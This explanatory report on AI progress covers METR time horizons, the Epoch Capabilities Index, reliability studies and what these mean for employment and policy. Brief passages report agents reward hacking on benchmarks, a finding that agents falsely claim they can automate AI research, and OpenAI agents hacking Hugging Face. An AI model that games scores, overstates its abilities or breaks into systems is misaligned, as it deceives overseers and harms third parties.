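# When Will Rapid AI Progress Have Decisive Effects on Jobs and Policy?

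## What would it mean for AI progress to become decisive?

Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) has gone from producing short passages of text to completing software tasks that take a professional a full day. By several measures its capabilities have grown exponentially, but its effects on employment remain small or disputed. Economists, AI researchers and forecasters disagree about whether and when further gains will put many people out of work, and about how soon governments will face decisions on AI that are hard to reverse.

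### Models, agents and benchmarks

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as generating text, images or audio. Frontier models are the most capable of these at a given date. Most are large language models, programs that developers train to predict text and then train further to follow instructions, write code and work through problems. Their abilities are uneven. When Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026, leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but could still miscount the objects in a picture.

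An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or software for running code, to carry out a user's task over many steps on its own. For example, an agent asked to fix a faulty program reads the code, changes it, runs the tests and tries again if they fail.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Wiblin (2026) puts most weight on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines about 40 benchmarks into one score so that models released at different times can be compared. Another common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task that researchers predict an agent will complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by the hours a human expert would need.

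A quantity grows exponentially when it always takes the same time to double. If that doubling time is D, the quantity after a time t is its starting value multiplied by 2^(t/D). Wiblin gives a recent doubling time of four months for time horizons in software work. At that pace, a one-hour horizon becomes eight hours after a year and sixty-four after two.

### From capability to employment

Several steps separate a model that can do a task from a worker who loses a job because of it. In rough order, they are capability, reliability, adoption by firms, changed tasks and changed employment, and a delay can arise at any of them. *Position* (Lee, 2026), a paper on forecasting AI's effects on labour, distinguishes what AI systems can do from what people use them for, and both from the later changes in workflows, firms and total employment.

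Reliability is the share of attempts at a kind of task that succeed without human repair. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, came close to measuring it directly. They had 41 language models attempt more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, then asked people with experience of the work whether a manager would accept each answer without edits. They said yes 60% of the time. An employer would still have to check every answer to find the other 40%, which can use up much of the time saved.

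It also matters whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is its success rate over repeated runs. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Imagine two agents that each succeed 60% of the time. One completes the same six tasks out of ten on every run, so its average consistency is 1. The other has a 60% chance at each task, and scores 0.04. A manager could give the first agent its six tasks and leave the other four to staff, but couldn't safely give the second agent any. Real agents seem to fall in between. Wiblin reports a rule of thumb from METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, that at the 50% time horizon agents complete about a third of tasks every time, a third sometimes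 and a third never.

Rabanser and colleagues also tested whether agents can handle reworded instructions and faulty tools, and whether an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. Across 15 models, recent gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. The tests predate the newest models of late 2026, so the current gap between capability and reliability is uncertain, but rising capability alone may not close it.

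Even when a tool is reliable, people have to be persuaded to use it. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates the invention of AI methods from innovation (turning them into products), adoption (people or firms deciding to use those products) and diffusion (their use spreading through society). Adoption is slow for good reason where errors are dangerous. The paper describes a tool for predicting sepsis, made by the health-software company Epic, that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool had partly been detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. In less risky work the obstacles are more ordinary, and Lee lists cost, missing data, managers' beliefs and workers'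 acceptance among them.

Many people can also adopt AI without using it much. A survey cited in Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are old now, but the distinction between having a tool and working with it is still useful.

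Electricity is the classic case of a technology that firms adopted long before it changed their work. For nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, the benefits of electricity hardly showed in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned whole buildings around production lines, which required different hiring, training and supervision. The larger effects of AI may likewise come from reorganising workflows and moving people from producing work to checking it.

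The last step, from changed tasks to changed employment, is the least automatic. Economists often measure AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, but exposure does not by itself predict job loss. A firm that needs fewer hours for the same output may cut staff, or it may lower prices and sell more. Radiology is the standard example. In the mid-2010s, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, has since deployed more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and Prospect reports that it has 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. One employer is weak evidence about a whole profession, but this case does show that headcount can rise even where AI is heavily used.

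In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) put the lag between electrification and its productivity gains at two to four decades, but warn against assuming that the delays with AI will be as long. Software reaches users almost at once, and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own deployment.

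### Two meanings of "decisive"

For jobs, an effect is decisive when AI causes a large fall in employment or in the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who are working or looking for work. The definition includes participation because people who stop looking for work are no longer counted as unemployed. A correlation between AI use and employment isn't enough to show that AI caused the change. As Lee points out, labour shortages and rising wages can lead firms to invest in AI, so causation may run in either direction.

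A collapse in one occupation would not be enough to make AI's effect on jobs decisive. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches in over half of the US telephone network. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) calls this one of the largest automation investments in modern history. Operating had been among the most common jobs for American women, and most of those jobs disappeared. Overall employment among later cohorts of young women did not fall, because clerical and service work grew. But the paper finds that women who were already operators were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations or out of work a decade later. The change was decisive for them, though it would have had little visible effect on total employment.

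For policy, AI progress becomes decisive at the point after which a wrong decision is very hard to correct, whether the mistake is acting too early or too late. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench rules that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. According to UN News' *AI explained*, a United Nations scientific panel warned in July 2026 that effective global governance is still possible but may not remain so.

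AI progress can have decisive effects on policy without having them on jobs, and vice versa. Suppose a company trains a model that can break into well-defended computer systems. Governments would urgently need to decide who may use it and how the company must secure it, even if the company never releases it and no employer ever buys it. Part of this scenario has already happened. In 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to a note from the producers of Wiblin's episode.

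Suppose that cheap, dependable software takes over invoices, appointments and insurance forms, and that employers dismiss most of their clerical staff, who cannot find other work. Employment would fall steeply, even if the software had no more dangerous abilities than AT&T's switches. Governments could respond after the losses began, with income support or retraining, but what happened to the telephone operators suggests that late help would leave some workers worse off.

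This difference affects what governments should watch. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capability exists, organisations deploy it, and society changes measurably as a result. They argue that governments should base safety and security measures on which capabilities exist, because some are dangerous before anyone deploys them widely. Labour and education policy, they argue, can follow observed economic effects.

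### Why a steady curve can have sudden, slow or absent effects

If AI progress is exponential, we can't tell when it becomes decisive by looking for the point where the curve bends upward, because an exponential curve has no such point. It grows by the same factor in every equal interval. The apparent bend moves when the scale of the chart changes, and on a logarithmic scale the curve is a straight line.

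The point at which a doubling starts to matter depends on something outside the curve. Take a job made up of forty-hour projects, and agents whose time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every four months. After twenty months the horizon is thirty-two hours and the job looks untouched. Less than six weeks later the horizon passes forty. A job made up of four-hour projects would have reached the same point after only eight months. (Real time horizons are not sharp cut-offs, so the crossing would be blurrier than this.)

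The effect can be sharper in tasks with many steps. If one mistake ruins a twenty-step task, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in 36% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in 82%. Wiblin gives roughly this explanation for the sudden enthusiasm for coding agents in late 2025, when errors became rare enough that delegating a well-specified task was quicker than doing it. The programmer Andrej Karpathy went from dismissing agents as "slop" in October to describing an earthquake in the profession two months later. Yet progress on the ECI had continued at about the same pace since September 2024.

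Coding may be unusual in this respect. Mertens and colleagues contrast "crashing waves", in which models go quickly from nearly always failing at a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding, with "rising tides", in which performance improves gradually across tasks. Their data look like a rising tide. The predicted success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks ten times as long, and newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks. That makes abrupt change less likely across office work as a whole, though a slow rise in quality can still make replacing staff profitable for a particular employer. Electrification remains the example of a slow effect, and radiology the example of a capability that has so far eliminated few or no jobs.

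### Where the disagreements lie

One dispute is whether AI progress will continue at its current pace. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress to 2030 will slow, continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically. The outcome depends largely on research acceleration, meaning how many times faster AI capabilities improve because AI systems help with AI research. Wiblin thinks that if a company could replace its entire research staff with AI, its progress might only double in speed, because chips for experiments would still be scarce, or might become ten or twenty times faster.

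People also disagree about whether benchmarks reflect real work. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that the easier a task is to score, the less it resembles what professionals do. For example, a high mark on the bar exam reveals little about the ability to practise law. The study by Mertens and colleagues partly answers this objection, because experienced workers judged AI's answers to realistic tasks and accepted most of them. But a job is more than a collection of separate tasks, and Wiblin knows of no measure that shows whether AI is catching up on the messy parts of jobs.

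The deepest disagreement may be over how AI capability affects employment. Narayanan and Kapoor expect economic transformation to take decades, even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, because organisations change slowly. Their opponents reply that much more capable systems could learn on the job and remove the obstacles to their own use. Sarma and colleagues observe that current figures do little to settle this, because small effects today are consistent with both a technology that will always spread slowly and one in the early years of a large transformation. A computer scientist who forecasts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who sees no major effect on work before 2045 could both be right.

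## How fast are AI capabilities improving?

The case that AI capabilities are growing exponentially rests mostly on two measures, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Progress on both sped up around 2024 and has stayed fast since. But the newest models' time horizons are hard to estimate precisely, because METR has too few tasks that they fail.

### How METR measures a time horizon

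METR, a nonprofit, starts from a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task comes with full instructions and automatic scoring. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives two examples. Training a classifier, a program that sorts data into categories, takes a person about 45 minutes. Training an image model that resists deliberately misleading pictures takes about four hours.

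METR first times people on these tasks. It hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In the original study, these professionals earned bonuses for speed or success and had to stop after eight hours, as emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* explains.

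METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), so a very slow attempt counts for less than it would in an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took on the task while checking it for faults. All these people are new to the project, and someone who already knew it would probably be quicker.

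Then the agents attempt the same tasks. METR connects each model to a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and manages its steps, and adjusts the set-up on a small group of practice tasks. In the main test, the agent makes six separate attempts at each task, within limits on time and on how much text it can process. Reviewers look for reward hacking, where an agent gets a high score without doing what the task intended, and change those scores where necessary. The process involves about a thousand runs and typically takes at least a week or two.

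The last step is to fit a curve to the results. METR uses a logistic curve, which has the shape of a flattened S, to relate the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human expert takes to do the task, p(t) is the predicted chance that the agent completes it, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The positive number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits h and β to the agent's successes and failures.

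When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% horizon. Setting p(t) to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × 2^(−1.386/β). The 1.386 is the natural logarithm of 4, because an 80% chance means odds of four to one.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of ten hours and a β of 0.6. The curve predicts that it will complete 95% of twenty-minute tasks, 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of ten-hour tasks and 23% of forty-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore two hours, a fifth of its 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the better guide to which tasks people could hand over with only occasional repairs.

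Using the logarithm of the time humans need for a task assumes that each doubling makes the task harder by the same amount, whether from one hour to two or from ten to twenty. This is only roughly true. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks, so models could advance from one to the other unusually easily.

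METR estimates the uncertainty in the horizon by bootstrapping. It draws many random samples from its own tasks and runs, refits the curve to each one, and records how much the horizon changes. The confidence interval is wide when a few tasks strongly affect the estimate.

A ten-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person ten hours. People often mistake it for the time the agent spends working, but agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also refers to tasks whose parts depend on one another. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

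Many employers would care most about a 99% horizon, and METR doesn't publish one. To measure it, METR would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends.

### From seven months to under four

Kwa and colleagues (2025) published the first paper on the method in March 2025. They estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the most capable models, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes, and that the frontier models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. OpenAI's GPT-2, the model at the start of that period, had a horizon of two seconds. Going from two seconds to 50 minutes takes about ten and a half doublings, which is about one every seven months over six years.

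METR also fitted a straight line and a hyperbola (a curve that goes to infinity at a particular date) to these results, but the exponential matched the data much better. METR also rejects a curve that levels off, because it has seen no sign of the growth slowing.

In January 2026, METR revised its estimates in *Time Horizon 1.1*. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, bringing the total from 170 to 228, and corrected 53, often because a description was confusing or the task was easy to cheat on. The estimated doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, or about six and a half months. For models since 2023, the estimate fell from 165 days to 131, with an interval of 107 to 161.

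The models behind those two figures were mostly the same, so this drop came largely from the change in tasks. On the new tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Lowering the early estimates and raising the later ones made the trend line steeper. METR considers the new collection better overall but acknowledges that the trend is "somewhat sensitive to task composition".

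Changing the software that runs the agents had smaller effects. With the old tasks and new software, Opus 4.5 went from 289 minutes to 270, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 122 to 164. Both changes were well inside the margin of error.

The choice of starting year makes more difference than either. On the revised data, the doubling time is 196 days if the trend starts in 2019, 131 days if it starts in 2023 and 89 days if it starts in 2024. At these rates, the horizon would grow by a factor of 3.6, 7 or 17 in a year.

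METR's November 2026 update puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises a report in The Information. That is about 110 days, or tenfold growth in a year. Together, the available estimates suggest that horizons have grown much faster since 2023 or 2024 than before, with a doubling time of somewhere between three and four and a half months. The drop from seven months to 131 days to 110 days is weaker evidence that progress is getting steadily faster, because the estimates rest on different tasks and periods, and 110 days is longer than METR's own 89-day figure for the models of 2024 and 2025.

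The growth in individual models' horizons is easier to see side by side. The figures from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 are METR's revised estimates.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
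| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a work-week | |

This list of the best models at each date is incomplete. METR has limited staff and skips some releases. In the spring of 2026, it had no estimates for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

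### Why the old tasks ran out

METR needs plenty of failed tasks to locate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. If the agent passes nearly every task, that point is near or beyond the length of the longest tasks tested, and the estimate depends on a handful of long tasks.

The original collection was bound to reach this limit quickly. Most of the tasks that determined its results took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The January revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This reduced the uncertainty for Opus 4.5, whose confidence interval had extended to 4.4 times the central estimate and now extended to 2.3 times. But people had completed only five of the 31 long tasks under timed conditions, and the lengths of the rest were estimates.

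Opus 4.6 was released in February, within weeks of the revision. In March Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had recently joined METR, described its result as very noisy, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) nevertheless treats the result as a sign that Cotra had been too cautious. In January Cotra had predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40, and Opus 4.6 was already halfway to 24.

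Claude Mythos Preview exceeded the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. METR tested an early version in March 2026 and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks lasted 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. The tasks could still have shown that a much stronger model was better than Mythos Preview, but not by how much. METR stopped giving precise figures above 16 hours and marked that range on its chart as unreliable.

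METR responded to this with its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports on public models' abilities in work relevant to speeding up AI research. The full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new collection includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original, along with some open-ended tasks that call for judgement, at which models are still worse than people. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work-week, close to the 40 hours at the upper end of Cotra's January forecast.

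The new collection has longer tasks, but its human times are mostly estimates, as Faisal notes. To measure the time from three successful attempts at a forty-hour task, METR would have to pay for at least 120 hours of skilled work, and for more whenever somebody failed. For a task of several months, this would be close to impossible.

If those estimates are wrong, the horizons will be wrong too, but the doubling time may still be right. If METR overestimated the time for every task by 50%, each model's horizon would be 50% too long, but the ratio between any two models' horizons would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's earlier data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that an error in human times as large as the typical difference between two people could shift the horizons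 by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time would be wrong only if the errors were larger for long tasks than for short ones, which could happen because METR had to estimate the times for most of the long tasks.

### A second measure

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, produces the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses only models' scores on existing benchmarks (41, according to Epoch AI's overview), so it doesn't require timing humans.

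The ECI addresses a common problem with benchmarks. Models soon score close to 100% on an old test, which makes it less useful for comparing them, while the weaker models of a few years ago would score close to zero on a new one. The ECI links tests of different difficulty through models that were tested on more than one of them. Suppose model A scores 90% on an arithmetic test and 30% on an algebra test, and model B scores 90% on the algebra test and 30% on a set of research problems. Epoch can use A's results to estimate how much harder the algebra is than the arithmetic, and B's to estimate how much harder the research problems are than the algebra. If model C is tested only on the research problems, Epoch can still compare it with A, although the two have no test in common.

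The calculation uses the same kind of curve as METR's:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. Epoch estimates all of these together from every score it has, so nobody has to decide by hand which tests are hard. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a rating. Because each new result enters the same calculation, a model's rating can shift slightly even when its own scores haven't changed. Epoch now uses a Bayesian statistical model, which produces a range of plausible values for each quantity. Barry (2026) argues in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives a sounder estimate of the uncertainty.

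The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum. In principle, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* reports that when the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a ten-point gain means about four times the time horizon, and steady linear growth in the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon.

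Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether four measures of AI capabilities had kept rising in a straight line: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, including a single straight line, two separate lines and several curves that bend upwards. It then checked how well each curve predicted the following six months, added the next data point and repeated the test. This is a fairer comparison than asking which curve best fits the past, because a flexible curve can match past data closely and still forecast badly.

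Progress had clearly sped up on three of the four measures. Drawing one line for reasoning models and another for the rest gave the best predictions. Reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. These models started from a higher level than the others and improved two to three times as fast. But several upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch couldn't settle on a precise growth rate.

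WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have been training for. Epoch also had only a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The three measures that sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

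The break looks different when each company has its own trend line. In a 2026 post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 speed-up was at OpenAI, whose models then dominated the frontier. Anthropic's rate of improvement did not change that year but roughly doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic has since taken the lead. The two companies each doubled their pace once, about a year apart, so the frontier's pace did not double twice. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got its gains from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did, whereas others credit the help that coding agents now give to AI research.

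The latest record on the index is 174, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that this is higher than the trend for reasoning models before OpenAI's Astra would have predicted. Still, the scores of three leading models suggest a fairly even pace. Scores rose by 20 points in the 14 months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025), or 1.4 points a month, and by 24 points in the 15 months from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, or 1.6 points a month.

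If five points on the index equal one doubling of the time horizon, a 24-point gain in 15 months would be nearly five doublings, or about one every three months. This is a little faster than the 3.6-month doubling time in METR's update. The conversion rate dates from the launch of the index and may have drifted, so the two measures agree about as closely as could be expected. Both depend a good deal on coding, so their agreement is weaker evidence about other kinds of work.

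### From a work-week to a work-year

If the doubling time stays constant, it takes only a line of arithmetic to project the time horizon forward. To grow from a horizon of H₀ to one of H takes

months = D × log₂(H / H₀)

where D is the doubling time in months. Take 40 hours as the starting point in November 2026. A work-month is about 167 hours, which is 2.1 doublings away. A work-year of 2,000 hours is fifty times the starting point, or 5.6 doublings away.

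| Doubling time | Months to a work-month (167 hours) | Months to a work-year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (November 2026 update) | 7.4 | 20.3 |
| 4.3 months (131 days, models since 2023) | 8.9 | 24.3 |
| 7 months (first paper) | 14.4 | 39.5 |

At the fastest of these rates, agents would reach work-month tasks in the summer of 2027 and work-year tasks in the summer of 2028. At the slowest, they would reach them in early 2028 and early 2030.

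The 40-hour figure is somewhat uncertain because it is a rounding of "about a work-week" in press accounts of METR's update. METR's earlier results offer a rough check. Going from 5.3 hours for Opus 4.5, which METR first measured in December 2025, to 40 hours in November 2026 takes 2.9 doublings in eleven months, or one every 3.8 months, which fits well. Starting instead from the 16 hours measured for Mythos Preview in March gives only 1.3 doublings in eight months, or one every six months. But if the true figure for Mythos Preview was 8.5 hours, the bottom of its interval, the doubling time is again short, at 3.6 months. Forty hours is plausible, but the spring measurements are too imprecise to confirm it.

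An error in the starting point has a limited effect on the projection. If the real figure is 20 hours, every date moves later by one doubling time, which is 3.6 months at the recent rate. An error in the doubling time has a larger effect the further ahead the projection goes. If the doubling time is 7 months instead of 3.6, the work-month arrives seven months later and the work-year nineteen months later.

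The projection also assumes that the doubling time won't change, but it did around 2024, after developers found a new way to train models. A chip shortage could lengthen it, and AI systems that do more of the research could shorten it. The forecast will be hard to test in any case. METR ran out of tasks at 16 hours and had to rely mostly on estimates to go further, and nobody has a collection of year-long software projects with known human times. If agents do reach a work-year, there may be no reliable way to measure it.

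Even if these dates are right, they are for a 50% chance of success. With a β of 0.6, as in the earlier example, the 80% horizon is about 2.3 doublings behind the 50% horizon, so it would reach a work-month roughly eight months later at the recent rate and sixteen months later at the old one.

A work-year in METR's sense also differs from what an employee does in a year. It is one coherent, well-specified project in software or a related field, done by someone who starts with little context, whereas most employees spend the year on many shorter tasks connected by their knowledge of the firm and its customers. METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains but at different levels, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. In a field where the horizon is a hundred times shorter than in software, agents would reach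 any given horizon 6.6 doublings later. That is a delay of about two years if the horizon in that field doubles every 3.6 months, and nearly four if it doubles every seven.

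## Do the measured gains carry over to real work?

AI agents are getting better at real work as well as at benchmarks, but they started from a much lower level at real work. OpenAI's researchers give some of their work to agents. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents succeeded without help 23% of the time in March 2026 and 46% of the time in the autumn. An agent with a time horizon of a work-week should succeed much more often on tasks this short. How soon AI could affect jobs depends partly on the size of this gap between benchmark results and real work, and even more on whether the gap is growing.

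### What a time horizon leaves out

METR doesn't claim that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, though Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share METR's chart often imply it. METR explains that even an agent with an eight-hour horizon couldn't take over a professional's working day. The tasks it measures are mostly about software, and the human times come from people new to each project. The tasks are also "cleaner" than ordinary work, because most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score.

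*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that agents did much worse on less structured, "messier" tasks. Code can also pass every automatic test and still be too untidy for a colleague to maintain. When METR later judged agents' output as a whole instead of relying on such tests, the agents' performance dropped substantially.

Automatic scoring also makes the benchmark more like the models' training, which relies heavily on tasks that a computer can score. In a January 2026 METR note, one of the original study's main authors concedes that a scored task would have to be more realistic than the AI companies' own training tasks to avoid overstating the models' abilities at all. Such tasks are hard for a small nonprofit to create.

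Time horizons vary widely outside software. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models saw poorly. The January note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, when its software horizon was around two hours. Even in software, OpenAI found that the price of a job on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark built from paid freelance jobs, did not correlate with a model's chance of completing it. Price should be a fair proxy for hours of work, and the note does not explain why the correlation is missing.

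A time horizon of X hours doesn't mean that a manager can hand over every task shorter than X hours. Some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because errors are damaging or hard to spot. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of automation, because an agent that needs help half as often will tend to fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes longer to fix.

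### How well do the numbers hold up?

Fithian and Drew Nguyen reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty from the models' successes and failures, then fitted a flexible curve relating that difficulty to the time humans take. Human time was a good guide to difficulty overall, but 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than 2-minute ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

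Frontier models crossed that flat stretch between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so some of the growth in those two years may have come easily. The flat stretch can't explain the growth since then, which was all above it. Growth from one hour in February 2025 to about forty hours in November 2026 is 5.3 doublings in 21 months, or one every four months. Fithian doesn't dispute the exponential trend.

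The models' time horizons are less certain than the doubling times. ErnestScribbler's robustness check found doubling times stable to within 10%, but ErnestScribbler estimates that counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could also be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which only METR has the data to check. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short, so the newest models' measured horizons would be too low and true progress would be faster than the chart shows.

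As the tasks become too easy for the models, the estimates also depend more on the analyst's choices. A METR note from March 2026 describes a mistake in regularisation, a technique that pulls statistical estimates away from extreme values. Correcting it cut the newest models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less.

The 80% horizon deserves the most caution, although it is the more useful figure for an employer. METR fits a curve with only two parameters, so it can't adjust the top of the curve separately from the bottom. If a new model starts to complete a few very long tasks, the fitted curve gets flatter and drops below 80% at a shorter task length. The model could therefore improve on hard tasks, do no worse on easy ones, and still get a lower 80% horizon. The January note calls the 80% figure "kind of an afterthought". *METR's data can't distinguish between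 trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. The paper also fits four plausible growth curves to METR's data, which match the past about equally well but give very different forecasts.

Some critics think METR understates progress. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* objects to using the same success rate for tasks of every length. People also fail more often on long tasks, so requiring a 50% success rate from an AI on a month-long project may set a higher standard than a person could meet. According to the post, when compared with people's own success rates, AI was approaching human-level horizons faster than METR's chart implied, and would reach them in late 2026 even under a stronger assumption about human ability. It is now late 2026, and agents may match short-term contractors on METR's kind of task, but OpenAI's figures make it hard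 to believe that they match researchers at research.

### Tasks that need judgement

METR's November update included tasks that are not scored automatically, chosen for their relevance to AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers graded the designs. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America, which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*, though other accounts describe the best designs as borderline useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the new tasks and said the results were unsurprising.

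One plausible reason for the weakness is that reinforcement learning needs quick, clear feedback on each attempt. A proof or a program can be checked in seconds, but it may take a year to find out whether a choice of research direction was right. If this is the main cause, progress on judgement could stay slower until developers find another way to train it.

Two other recent tests support the same conclusion. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. In that technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments with thousands of dollars of computing time, and their best effort achieved 15% of the human technique's gains. Owen and Bye conclude that AI can't yet automate AI R&D but will claim that it can.

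In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared AI's research questions and study designs with those in the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to come up with better questions.

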